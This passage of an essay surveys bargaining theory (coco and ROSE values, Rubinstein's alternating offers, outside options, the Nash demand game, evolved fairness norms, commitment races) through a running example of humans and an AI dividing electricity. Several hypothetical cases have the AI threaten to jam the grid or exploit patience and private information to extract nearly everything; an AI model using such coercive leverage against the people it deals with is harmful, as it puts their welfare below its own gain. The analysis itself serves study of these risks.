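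Kalai and Kalai nevertheless derive the coco value from axioms that they describe as principles of efficiency, fairness and stability. Besides efficiency, the important ones are these:

- Payoff dominance. If one party's payoff is higher than the other's whatever they do, its value must be at least as high.
- Monotonicity in actions. Losing an option never helps a party.
- Shift invariance. Adding a constant to a party's payoffs adds the same constant to its value.

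Their proof is easy to follow in the example. By jamming the grid, the AI can stay at least 30 units ahead of the humans. Imagine that this were its only option, and subtract 30 from all its payoffs. It would still never be behind, so payoff dominance gives it at least as much as the humans. Adding the 30 back puts it at least 30 ahead, and by monotonicity, restoring its other options cannot make it worse off. The humans can hold the AI's lead to 30 by the same reasoning, so the lead is exactly 30, and efficiency then gives 35–65. (The full proof adds an extra option so that the 100 units remain available throughout.)

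Payoff dominance is a fairness premise because it compares the parties' payoffs unit for unit. It protects people from threats that would hurt the threatener more than the victim. Monotonicity instead favors parties that can make threats, because acquiring a new weapon can never leave a party worse off and will often leave it better off.

Kalai and Kalai defend monotonicity with a story about two neighbours who share a lawn. Whoever waters it gets a benefit of 1 and the other gets 5, so they agree that one will water and the other will pay 2, leaving each with 3. If one neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the other will water anyway, and the neighbour with the broken sprinkler gets 5 without paying. Each would therefore have a reason to break their own sprinkler first, but monotonicity removes that reason by letting the neighbour who can still water collect the 2 by threatening to let the grass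 die. Kalai and Kalai concede that if one neighbour owns the lawn and the other only enjoys looking at it, charging for the view may seem unfair. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from ownership, which is not part of the game.

The ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", is a more direct attempt to make threats useless. The simplest case is one in which the AI alone decides what happens and the humans can only offer it money or electricity. Suppose it has three options:

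| The AI's action | Humans get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Run the joint project | 70 | 30 |
| Carry on alone | 20 | 40 |
| Jam the grid | 5 | 35 |

Without payments, the AI does best by carrying on alone. Under the ROSE value, the humans pay it just enough to run the project instead, which is slightly over 10 units. The humans end up with about 60 and the AI with about 40, compared with 35 and 65 under the coco value. The option of jamming the grid makes no difference, because the AI's best payoff on its own is 40 with or without it.

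When both sides can act, the rule averages over who has the initiative. The side with the initiative commits to an action and transfers just enough to the other side to make it respond in the way that maximises the total. Let *E* be the most a side can get this way. Each side's ROSE value is half the largest possible total, plus half the difference between its *E* and the other's. In the table, the AI's *E* is 40 and the humans' is 60.

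In the one-sided case, the ROSE value is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, the most important of which is threat resistance. It requires that the division stay the same if a party gains a way to destroy other people's utility without losing any of its own. The proof starts from a game in which the AI can only choose between outcomes of (60, 40) and (70, 30), with the humans' payoff first. The humans are sure of 60 and the AI of 40, so that is the division. If the AI can also destroy utility at will, the division stays the same by threat resistance. Adding the outcomes (20, 40) and (5, 35) changes nothing either, because the AI could already produce them by destroying utility from (60, 40). Removing (60, 40) and the power to destroy then leaves the three options in the table. Losing options cannot help the AI, so it gets at most 40, and it can still guarantee itself 40 by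 carrying on alone.

The reason for accepting threat resistance is prudence rather than fairness, since giving more to an AI that has a weapon gives it a reason to build one. This supports a policy that humans adopt before the AI decides whether to arm itself. Once a committed AI has made its threat, however, humans get 5 units if they refuse and 35 if they give in. The AI could also adopt a policy in advance of always carrying out its threats, and best response alone does not determine whose policy should prevail. The value's inventor acknowledges not having derived it from more basic assumptions about how agents behave.

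The protection is also incomplete. An AI might arrange matters so that every human response except surrender turned out badly. The ROSE value still rewards conditional threats like this, though the reward depends on what the threatener stands to gain, not on how much damage it could do. The rule can also leave very little for whoever does the work. A baker who had already baked a loaf and had no other use for it would get about a cent. The baker could avoid this by agreeing on a price before buying the flour, but an AI or a human worker who had already done their part would be in the same position as the baker with the loaf.

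In *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, Studtmann (2025) selects the disagreement points on moral grounds, using a rule that combines Kantian duty with utilitarian concern for others. Rational agents who apply it choose maximal disagreement points and treat them as rights. He argues that this equalises bargaining power and so answers Rawls's complaint about threat advantage. A related rule for dividing the surplus satisfies symmetry, efficiency, scale invariance, strong monotonicity and a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. No ordinary bargaining solution has all of these properties, but the division Studtmann's rule selects is sometimes impossible. He offers the rule as an ideal that workable rules such as Nash's can approximate.

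Studtmann is open about his moral premise, which determines most of the division. If rights guaranteed 45 units to each side in the electricity example, only 10 would be left to bargain over. An AI that did not already accept the premise would have no reason to start bargaining from those guarantees.

### How people respond to fallbacks

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) found that subjects responded to changes in their own and their opponent's disagreement payoffs only about half as much as the theory predicts. The subjects bargained with a series of opponents over a known sum. Each round, the experimenters randomly drew new, unequal disagreement payoffs and told both sides what they were.

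At half the predicted response, an extra unit of fallback raises a party's share by a quarter of a unit instead of half a unit. If humans and an AI behaved like these subjects, fallbacks of 20 and 40 would produce a split of about 45–55 instead of 40–60, and the threat to jam the grid would reduce the humans' share by 2.5 units instead of 5.

The muted response appeared both when subjects made simultaneous demands and when they bargained freely. It appeared in early and late rounds, so inexperience is not a good explanation, and it survived moderate changes in the stakes. Anbarci and Feltovich show that standard expected-utility models cannot explain it, even with risk aversion, but that it can be explained by a simple model in which people also care about what the other person gets. A similar pattern might arise if people are drawn to an equal split because it is an obvious place to agree,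 an effect Schelling emphasised.

This experiment assigned fallbacks at random, so nobody had earned a high one or lowered an opponent's on purpose. People might well respond differently to a deliberate threat, perhaps by refusing out of anger. If a strong fallback brings less advantage because bargainers care about the other side, this will help humans only when the AI they face has some concern for them or has learned to bargain as if it did.

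## Patience, the order of offers and outside options

So far the shares have depended on what each side would have without a deal, but not on how the talks proceed or how long they last. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which a party's share depends on how patient it is and, to a lesser degree, on who makes the first offer.

### Rubinstein's game

Suppose humans and an AI are dividing 100 units of electricity, and neither side gets anything until they agree. One side proposes a division. If the other refuses, it makes its own proposal a month later, and they keep taking turns for as long as necessary. Both sides value the electricity less the longer they wait for it. The humans' discount factor is 0.9, meaning that 100 units next month are worth as much to them as 90 now. The AI's discount factor is 0.99.

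Many divisions are equilibria here, as they are when both sides name their demands. For example, the AI could plan to demand 99 units every time and refuse anything less, and the humans would then do best to accept 1. But if the humans offered it 98.5 units, the AI would do better to accept, because 99 units next month are worth only 98.01 to it now. Rubinstein excludes bluffs like this by requiring each party's plan to be a best response at every point the talks could reach, including points the plans themselves would never lead to. Plans that meet this requirement form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

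Call the first proposer party 1 and write δ₁ and δ₂ for the discount factors. Let *x* be the fraction party 1 keeps when it proposes, and *y* the fraction party 2 keeps when it proposes. Each proposer offers the other side exactly what waiting for its own turn would be worth:

1 − *x* = δ₂*y* and 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If the humans propose first, they get 0.01/0.109 of the total, or 9.2 units. If the AI proposes first, it gets 0.1/0.109, or 91.7 units, which leaves the humans 8.3. Either way, the other side accepts the first offer.

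*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reproduces a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that there is no other subgame-perfect equilibrium. In our example, the AI can never get more than 100 units, so refusing an offer is worth at most 99 to it, and the humans can be sure of 1 unit when they propose. They will therefore turn down anything below 0.9 when the AI proposes, so the AI gets at most 99.1. Refusing is then worth at most 98.1 to the AI, and the humans can be sure of 1.9 when they propose. Repeating these steps raises the humans' minimum towards 9.2. By the same reasoning, their maximum falls from 100 to 90.1, then to 81.3, and also approaches 9.2.

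Nothing in this proof assumes that the parties should be treated equally. They get nearly equal shares only if they are equally patient:

| Humans' discount factor | AI's discount factor | Humans' share if they propose first | Humans' share if the AI proposes first | Humans' share with very rapid offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 9.2 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
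| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the last column, the monthly discount factors are unchanged but the gap between offers shrinks towards zero, so it no longer matters who goes first. A party's discount rate is ρ = −ln δ, which is 0.105 a month for the humans and 0.010 for the AI. The humans' share becomes the AI's rate divided by the sum of the two rates. This share depends only on relative patience, so the humans gain nothing by becoming ten times more patient if the AI does the same.

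### The link to Nash

As the time between offers shrinks, the outcome of Rubinstein's game approaches the asymmetric Nash solution, even if utility is curved. Let party 1's proposal give utilities (*u*₁, *u*₂) and party 2's proposal (*v*₁, *v*₂). Each proposal leaves the other side indifferent between accepting and waiting, so *v*₁ = δ₁*u*₁ and *u*₂ = δ₂*v*₂. If we raise each party's utility to the power 1/ρ, where ρ is that party's discount rate, one round of delay shrinks both results by the same factor, so their product is the same for both proposals. As the rounds get shorter, the proposals converge along the edge of the feasible set, and they can meet only where that product is largest. Each party's bargaining power, its weight in Nash's formula, is therefore 1/ρ, a measure of its patience.

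Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare this model with one in which the parties don't mind waiting, but each refusal might end the talks for good. Both sides face the same risk, so they have equal weights, and the outcome approaches the ordinary Nash solution as the risk becomes small. When the parties are impatient and the talks might also break down, each party's bargaining power is 1/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which outside events break off the talks. If λ is 0.1 a month and a breakdown leaves both sides with nothing, the humans' share in the main example rises from 8.7 units to 35, because the risk of breakdown gives even a patient AI a reason to hurry.

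These results belong to the Nash programme. Nash proposed testing a bargaining solution by writing down the moves of a negotiation and checking whether the solution appears as an equilibrium. Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) calls Rubinstein's model the programme's "great success". But a different negotiation can support a different solution. Hervé Moulin designed one in which the parties first bid for the right to make the opening proposal, and it leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The programme therefore replaces a choice among axioms with a choice among procedures. It isn't meant to determine which procedure is fair, and Binmore and colleagues list "What is a just agreement?" among the questions to which their theory has only peripheral relevance.

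### How patient an AI would be

A party in this model can be impatient and still rational, because its discount factor is part of its preferences and consistency allows any value between 0 and 1. People have good reasons to discount. Some will die before a late agreement benefits them, and a town whose water plant is failing cannot wait a year. An AI with ample reserves and no natural lifespan would have neither reason. If its discount rate approached zero while the humans' rate stayed the same, the humans' share would approach zero too.

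Still, an AI with no lifespan is not necessarily patient. A developer might retire or retrain it before the electricity arrives, and the AI would then lose a lot from the delay unless it cared about what its successor received. An AI that could grow would also lose by waiting. Suppose it could use electricity to double its operations every year, and valued a delivery by what it would grow into. Getting the delivery a year late would halve its value, giving the AI a yearly discount factor of 0.5. Humans with a yearly factor of 0.9 would then get 87 of the 100 units.

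Speed is a separate advantage, which the standard model leaves out because it gives both sides the same time to reply. Suppose both sides are equally patient, but the humans need 24 hours to agree on a counteroffer and the AI needs one hour. When the humans refuse an offer, they then lose about 24 times as large a fraction of its value to delay as the AI does when it refuses one. With these delays, the two equations give the humans only about 4 units. Humans could avoid most of this loss by preparing replies in advance or having a fast system of their own negotiate for them.

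The division also depends on whether the parties lose a percentage or a fixed amount each round they wait. In Rubinstein's fixed-loss case, if the humans lose 2 units each round and the AI loses 1, the AI gets all 100 units when it proposes first and 99 when the humans do. If the losses were reversed, the humans would get these shares. A difference of one unit per round is enough to determine which side gets nearly everything.

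### Options outside the talks

An outside option is something a party can have only by leaving the talks for good. Suppose the two sides are equally patient and make rapid offers, so each would get 50 units. If the humans find another supplier whose deal is worth 30 units to them, threatening to leave doesn't increase their share, because the AI knows they would rather have the 50. If the other deal is worth 70, they would leave rather than accept 50, so the AI has to offer 70. It doesn't have to offer more, because the humans have no better alternative.

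This is the outside option principle: an option has no effect unless it is worth more than the party would get by bargaining without it, and then the party gets exactly the option's value. If both sides have options that good, there is no deal. The familiar method of treating the same sums as disagreement payoffs gives very different answers. Here the AI has no alternative:

| Value of the humans' alternative | Humans' share if it is an outside option | Humans' share if it is a disagreement payoff |
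|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 70 | 70 | 85 |

Which column applies depends on when the humans get the money or electricity. Income that continues while the talks are deadlocked makes waiting easier, so it belongs in the disagreement point. For wage bargaining during a strike, Binmore and colleagues set the disagreement point at what the two sides receive while the strike lasts. Economists often use what each side would get by leaving instead.

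This distinction changes the outcome of the earlier example, in which the humans' fallback was 20 units of electricity and the AI's was 40. If both sides generate this electricity throughout the talks, the humans get 40 of the 100 units and the AI gets 60. If they can have it only by abandoning the joint project, equally patient parties split the 100 units evenly, because neither fallback is worth more than 50. An accident might also end the talks and force both sides onto their fallbacks. If that risk matters much more to them than delay does, the fallbacks again act as disagreement payoffs, even though neither side would choose to leave.

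An outside option helps a party most when its bargaining position is weak. Without one, the humans with a discount factor of 0.9 would get about 9 units from the patient AI. The supplier's offer, which was worthless to an equally patient party, would raise their share to 30. They would still get none of the extra value created by dealing with the AI instead of the supplier.

### Laboratory tests

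*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the outside option principle against the method that treats outside options as disagreement payoffs. The principle performed well by comparison.

Later results give the principle less support. *Gaming with Fairness*, by Zwick and Mak, describes a 1994 experiment by Eythan Weg and Zwick in which pairs divided $20, with one player losing $2.00 for every round of delay and the other $0.10. Theory predicts that the player with the lower cost will get almost everything. In half the games, players could also quit, which left both with nothing except the costs they had already run up. No self-interested player should use this option, so it should make no difference. But by players' third turn as the low-cost player moving first, 59% of games without the option ended with that player getting at least 80% of the money, compared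 with none of the games with it. Players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied discount factors, outside options, the risk of termination and who moved first in one design. The results largely refuted the theory's predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. But behaviour tended to differ more between conditions where the predictions differed more.

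Experiments on unequal patience have matched theory poorly when delay reduces the total by a percentage. In a 1990 experiment that Zwick and Mak also review, Weg and colleagues had players divide 60 Israeli shekels with no fixed limit on the number of rounds. They tested three pairs of discount factors. Rubinstein's formula gives the first mover 91% when the first and second movers' factors are 0.90 and 0.50, 60% when both are 0.67, and 18% when they are 0.50 and 0.90. The average final offers followed the opposite order, and a model based on equal payoffs fitted much better. But when Rapoport and colleagues used fixed costs instead, such as 0.1 shekels for one player and 2.5 for the other, experienced players with the lower cost generally got the extreme shares that theory predicts.

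*Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments* (Heggedal and McKay, 2024) repeated a well-known study of bargaining games with a last round. In three conditions, each with 50 subjects and 250 games, the predicted opening offers were 16%, 40% and 60% of the total. The average offers were all between 42% and 45%.

All of these experiments imitated impatience by shrinking the prize or charging for delay. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, made people wait for their money. Every refusal postponed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month, although the bargaining took place in a single session. The players with the shorter delay did better, as predicted, but the average effects were below 3.5% of the total. About half of all opening proposals were equal splits. When everybody had to wait an additional week even after an immediate agreement,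 the advantage was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that much of it came from wanting money immediately. Software without that preference might not show the same pattern.

People may simply need time to learn. *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way* (Binmore and Swierzbinski, 2006) describes an experiment in which subjects played 8 practice games against a computer programmed to accustom them to a particular division, then 16 games against each other. The discount factors were 0.9 and 0.8, and Rubinstein's solution was either 4 each or 8 for one player and 2 for the other, depending on which player was more patient. Subjects who had practised on an unequal division moved steadily towards 4 each when that was the solution, but those who had practised on 4 each barely moved towards 8 and 2. The full report, *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, concludes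 that learning, rationality and fairness all affect the outcome.

People seem to respond to bargaining advantages, but much more readily when the advantage is obvious, like a cost of $2.00 against $0.10, than when they have to calculate it. Inexperienced humans would therefore probably often refuse a patient AI that insisted on 91 units. The humans might lose by refusing, but the AI would lose something too.

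### When the answer stops being unique

Rubinstein's single answer depends on a fixed procedure, finely divisible shares, and common knowledge of preferences, meaning that each party knows both parties' preferences, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Changing any of these conditions can bring back the indeterminacy the model was meant to remove.

The prediction of a unique division depends on how finely the parties can divide what they are bargaining over. If they can trade only whole units out of 100 and both have the same discount factor above 0.99, every division is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome. A party loses less than one unit by waiting a round, so one that expects 30 units next time will refuse 29 now. Binmore and colleagues think that people usually perceive differences in money more finely than differences in the loss from a short delay, which would preserve the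 prediction. This is less obviously true of a machine that can exchange offers every millisecond.

Adding a third party has the same effect even if shares are perfectly divisible. In an example by Shaked, three players take turns proposing a division, and all must agree to it. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, any division can be an equilibrium outcome, including one that gives everything to one player. If a proposer asks for more than the others expect, at least one of the others is offered less than half. All three players then expect that player to receive everything in the next round. Waiting for that is worth at least half of the total to that player, who therefore refuses the offer.

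When a party can leave also matters. In the usual model of outside options, a party can leave only after hearing an offer and refusing it, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. Shaked considered fast markets in which a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer. That party can therefore present its offer as final, but the other side believes this only in some equilibria.

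The way a seller contacts buyers can change the price. Suppose a town is selling a site that one AI company values at 150 and another at 100. If the town announces prices to both companies and they can reply with competing bids, it gets about 100. If it has to telephone them one at a time, it gets about 75, the same as if the second company did not exist, because hanging up would only start another negotiation with a buyer who values the site less.

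The parties may also be able to affect each other's payoffs while they wait. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* represents this as a game that they play after every refused offer. If they are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, some with long delays, even though both parties are fully rational and fully informed.

Private information is probably the most serious problem for humans bargaining with an AI. In the fixed-cost case, suppose the humans lose 2 units per round and propose first, but don't know whether the AI loses 1 unit or 4. If they knew, they would get 1 unit in the first case and all 100 in the second. But if they think the chance of the higher cost is two thirds or less, any share from 2 units to 97 can be an equilibrium outcome, and the AI accepts it whether its own cost is high or low. These outcomes are stable because the humans would take any unexpected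 move by the AI as proof that its cost is high and become tougher, so the AI doesn't try one.

In *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985), Rubinstein again gets a typically unique answer by restricting such beliefs. If the AI refuses an offer and makes a counteroffer that would be worth the delay only if its cost were the lower one, the humans have to conclude that its cost is low. The outcome then depends heavily on what the humans believed at the start. In this example, they get 96 or 100 units if they think the higher cost is 70% likely, but 4 or nothing if they think it is 60% likely. An AI would therefore have a strong incentive to appear patient. Binmore and colleagues regard such restrictions as tentative, because game theory has no firmly grounded principles for choosing among them.

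An AI with a low cost of delay might also prove it by waiting. In a model by Anat Admati and Motty Perry, a party can choose how long to delay its reply. If the humans are initially 70% confident that the AI's cost is high, a low-cost AI can stay silent for 25 rounds and then demand everything. The humans believe its cost is low and give in, because a high-cost AI would lose 100 units by waiting that long. By then the AI has lost 25 units and the humans 50. If the humans could have verified the AI's cost by inspecting it at the start, they would have got only 1 unit, but immediately.

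## Why many different splits can be rational

Unlike Rubinstein's model, the Nash demand game has no sequence of offers. Humans and an AI each name the number of units they want out of 100, without seeing the other's demand, and neither gets anything if the demands add up to more than 100.

Every exact division of the 100 units is an equilibrium, including the demands of 25 and 75 in the earlier example. A side that asked for more would get nothing, and one that asked for less would get less. Even if both sides demand all 100 and get nothing, they are in equilibrium, because neither could do better by changing its demand alone.

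In all of these equilibria, each side correctly predicts what the other will ask for, but rationality doesn't guarantee correct predictions. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) gives an example in which Jack demands 90% because he expects Jill to ask for 10%, and Jill demands 75% because she expects Jack to ask for 25%. Each can support this expectation with further beliefs about what the other believes. Both are rational and each knows that the other is, but they get nothing because their demands total more than 100%. Any pair of demands is possible under these assumptions.

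### Nash's smoothing argument

Nash proposed a way to choose among the equilibria. Suppose neither side knows exactly how much electricity there will be, so demands that add up to slightly more than 100 might still be compatible. Asking for one more unit then adds a small risk of getting nothing, say 2%. If one side is asking for 70 and the other for 30, the first would risk 1.4 units (2% of 70) to gain 1, so it should ask for less, while the second would risk only 0.6, so it should ask for more. The incentives balance only at 50–50, where each side would risk 1 unit to gain 1.

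More generally, let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that demands of *x* and *y* are compatible. One side maximises *x* × *p* and the other maximises *y* × *p*. Each takes the other's demand as given, so if a pair of demands maximises *xy* × *p*, each demand is a best response to the other. As the uncertainty shrinks, *p* approaches 1 for feasible pairs and 0 for the rest. The maximising pair therefore approaches the feasible pair with the largest *xy*, which is Nash's solution.

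The argument isn't compelling, because it replaces the original game with a different one. When both sides know the total, 30–70 is as much an equilibrium as 50–50. Some uncertainty is realistic, but Nash's result depends on both sides sharing it. Suppose the AI can measure the total exactly and only the humans are unsure. If the humans ask for 30 and the AI asks for whatever is left, the humans can't ask for 31 without making the combined demands exceed the total. The same holds if they ask for 70, so a wide range of divisions is possible again. A far more capable AI might well have this kind of advantage.

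### Repeated dealings

Repeated dealings don't narrow the range of rational splits much either. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side plays either dove or hawk. Two doves get 2 each, and two hawks get 1 each. If a hawk faces a dove, the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets 0. Hawk is better in a single game whatever the other side does, so both sides play it and get 1. If they play indefinitely and care enough about the future, they can sustain cooperation, because each can punish the other by playing hawk.

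The same punishment can sustain a very lopsided arrangement. Suppose the humans always play dove, while the AI plays hawk in 49 of every 100 rounds. If either side departs from this pattern, both play hawk from then on. The humans average 1.02 per round and the AI averages 2.49. Patient humans would accept this, because if they rebelled, they would average only 1 per round afterward.

This is an instance of the folk theorem, which several game theorists discovered independently in the early 1950s. If the parties are patient enough, any feasible outcome that both prefer to no cooperation can be an equilibrium. The hard question for Binmore is therefore which of the many cooperative equilibria people will end up in.

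### Focal points and fairness norms

Schelling argued that people look for an outcome that stands out to everyone, which he called a focal point. If two people who can't communicate are offered a prize for naming the same number from 1 to 100, they often both choose 1, 50 or 100.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions of this kind from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to coordinate, the main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Additional reasoning didn't help. One OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote long justifications and then picked the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. When told to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models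 matched or outperformed people. This fits Schelling's view that focal points depend on shared experience and that players can't simply deduce them.

Binmore thinks fairness norms evolved to do the same job. For example, guests at a polite dinner party usually divide a scarce dish without discussing it. He traces this ability to food sharing within families, where a hunter who was lucky one day might go hungry the next. People later extended the practice to strangers. In his account, a fair deal is the one two people would reach if they didn't know which of them they would be. When no outsider can enforce agreements, he argues, this leads to one of Kalai's proportional solutions, in which each person's gain is proportional to a weight for their social worth.

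An example of Binmore's that Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, discusses shows how much these weights matter. Adam and Eve have to choose one of ten places to meet. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. These are the three most interesting places:

| Place | Adam gets | Eve gets | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
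| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 | Equal gains |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 | Nash's solution |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 | Largest total |

With equal weights, the fair outcome is place 6. But Binmore expects the weights to change over time until the fair outcome matches Nash's solution, which he regards as a prediction of what face-to-face bargaining would produce. In the example, this happens when Adam's weight is 3 and Eve's is 2, and both would then call place 7 fair.

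Ślepowroński points out that Binmore's norm takes people's relative power into account and can allow very unequal outcomes. If AI systems were more powerful than humans for generations, people might come to sincerely believe that a 10–90 split is fair. Binmore's theory may explain how a norm settles on one equilibrium, but it gives someone who prefers a different equilibrium no reason to accept the norm.

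### Conventions that evolve

Even splits can also emerge without anyone reasoning about them. Alexander and Skyrms simulated a large population in which randomly matched pairs divided ten dimes. Each individual had a fixed demand, and successful demands spread through imitation. Asking for half is the only demand that others cannot displace once everyone makes it. In LSE's *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor explains that two people making the same demand divide everything exactly only if each asks for half. If each asks for 60%, they get nothing, and if each asks for 40%, a fifth of the total goes unclaimed.

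But a population can get stuck before it reaches equal division. If two thirds ask for four dimes and one third asks for six, both groups average four dimes, so neither grows relative to the other. From random starting points, 62,209 of 100,000 runs ended with everyone asking for half. Another 27,469 ended in the mixture of fours and sixes, and the remaining 10,322 ended in more unequal mixtures.

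Equal division did much better when individuals interacted only with their neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 individuals on a grid, where each played against the eight around it and then copied the most successful. Equal division took over in 9,972 of 10,000 runs. In their main simulation with neighbours, equal division took over in about 16 generations, whereas populations with random matching took 46 to converge.

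The border between groups explains the difference. An individual who asks for six dimes and faces three neighbours asking for five can earn at most 30 dimes in a round. The neighbours across the border earn 35, and those one row behind them earn 40, so imitation spreads the equal split. When Alexander and Skyrms instead gave everyone eight random partners each generation, equal division won only 6,833 of 10,000 runs.

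Occasional random experiments also favour equal division. The economist Peyton Young showed that as these experiments become rarer, the share of time a population spends at the equal split approaches 100%. *Evolutionary bargaining games* (1991) similarly gives conditions under which the equilibria of the demand game converge on Nash's solution as the noise disappears. However, a population can take an extremely long time to reach the equal split. In a population of 10,000 stuck in the mixture of fours and sixes, 1,334 people who ask for six would have to switch to five at the same time.

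### Why the norm may not carry over to AI

In these simulations, individuals ask for the same amount whoever they meet, so those who ask for 60% sometimes meet each other. Humans and AI systems can usually tell each other apart. If every AI asks humans for 60 units and every human asks AIs for 40, no meeting fails, nothing is wasted, and nobody gains by asking for a different amount. The same is true of any other split that adds up to 100, so an equal split no longer has the advantage it had in a single population. O'Connor and the philosopher Justin Bruner have studied why unfair conventions are so common despite the earlier results.

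AI systems can also change their behaviour together. 1,334 people are very unlikely to change their demands independently at the same time, but a developer could retrain 1,334 copies of one model in a single run. This might end an unfair convention, but it could also end a fair one. If all the copies started asking for 60, each human would do best to ask for 40.

Enforcement is another problem. Ślepowroński describes hunter-gatherer societies in which people mock, ostracise and sometimes even kill those who accumulate too much power. This keeps people fairly equal because a few members can overpower any individual. The group could not restrain an AI in these ways if it was much stronger than all of them and did not need their goodwill.

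An AI trained on human writing may have learned to split things evenly even though rationality doesn't require it. But that habit would depend on its training, and further training could change it. AI systems may also develop their own conventions. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of language models agreed on names for things without central coordination. The groups developed biases that the individual models did not have.

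### Binding oneself first

A party can also commit to a split in advance, without waiting for a convention to form. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale, the buyer gets the house for $16,000.

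The buyer wins by giving up options, so being able to bind oneself can matter more than strength. Schelling argues that intelligence, money and military power are not always advantages in bargaining, and that "weakness is often strength". For example, a union leader who has stirred up the members may be unable to accept a lower wage, and a government can point to a law that its legislature won't meet in time to change.

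Humans could use the same tactic against a stronger AI, for instance by passing a law against any agreement that gives them less than half. But convincing commitments may be easier for software, because a developer can fix its behaviour in advance and let others inspect it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares such mechanisms to visibly throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Commitments can sometimes be undone, though. In Schelling's example, the seller could pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Humans might likewise persuade the developer to change the AI, if the developer still can.

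If both sides can commit to a demand, each has a reason to commit first. In Schelling's example of bargaining by letter, a commitment takes effect when the writer signs it, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives, so both may sign incompatible demands before they hear from each other.

Suppose each side must commit to demanding either 80 or 20 units without knowing what the other has chosen. In one symmetric equilibrium, each demands 80 three quarters of the time. A demand of 80 then succeeds only a quarter of the time, so it yields 20 units on average, the same as demanding 20. The talks fail 56% of the time, and each side averages 20 units, although they could have had 50 each.

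AI researchers call this a commitment race. A party that stops to find out what the other side will do may discover a binding demand and then have to give in to it.

### Refusing unfair offers at random

A party that always gives in to commitments encourages more of them, but one that refuses every unequal offer will lose deals over small disagreements. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggests accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In its example, a fair deal gives both sides 12, and they get 8 each if they fail to cooperate. Accepting 9 when the other side gets 14 would encourage such offers, but accepting 10 when it gets 11 would not, because it could have had 12 by being fair.

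Random refusals achieve the same thing when the parties are dividing a fixed amount. Suppose the humans consider 50–50 fair and the AI demands 70. If the humans accept with a probability of 5/7, the AI gets 70 × 5/7 = 50 units on average, the same as it would have got by asking for 50. If they accept slightly less often than that, the AI loses by asking for 70. In the table, the probabilities for unfair demands are one or two percentage points below the break-even level:

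| AI demands | Humans accept | AI's average | Humans' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 52 | 95% | 49.4 | 45.6 |
| 60 | 82% | 49.2 | 32.8 |
| 70 | 70% | 49.0 | 21.0 |
| 90 | 54% | 48.6 | 5.4 |

Under this policy, an AI that sincerely believes it deserves 52 units will still reach a deal 95% of the time. But if the AI insists on 70 anyway, the humans average 21 units, when they could have had 30 by accepting. Once the AI has made its demand, humans who care only about the units on offer do better to accept it. They therefore have to commit to the policy in advance, and the AI has to know that they have.

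The policy also requires each side to start with an idea of what split is fair. Suppose the AI follows the same policy but thinks a fair split gives it 70 and the humans 30. If the humans demand 50, it will accept with a probability just under 3/5, so that they get slightly less than 30 on average. Each side is then punishing the other for being unfair, and the policy doesn't determine which of them is right. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he is assuming a "magical" definition of the fair outcome, since there is no natural way to divide utility evenly. He hopes the parties will have a reason to settle on a common focal point.

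*Cooperative Oracles* gives a more general version in which the parties don't need to share one idea of fairness. Each party has a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited, and the procedure selects an efficient outcome from those acceptable to everyone. In one example, two players could get 1 each by cooperating fully, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For each unit a player falls short of 1.1, it wants the other's 0.8 reduced by 0.1. They still cooperate most of the time and end up with about 0.77 each, so both lose nearly a quarter of what they could have had because they disagree about what is fair.

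### Agents that can read each other's programs

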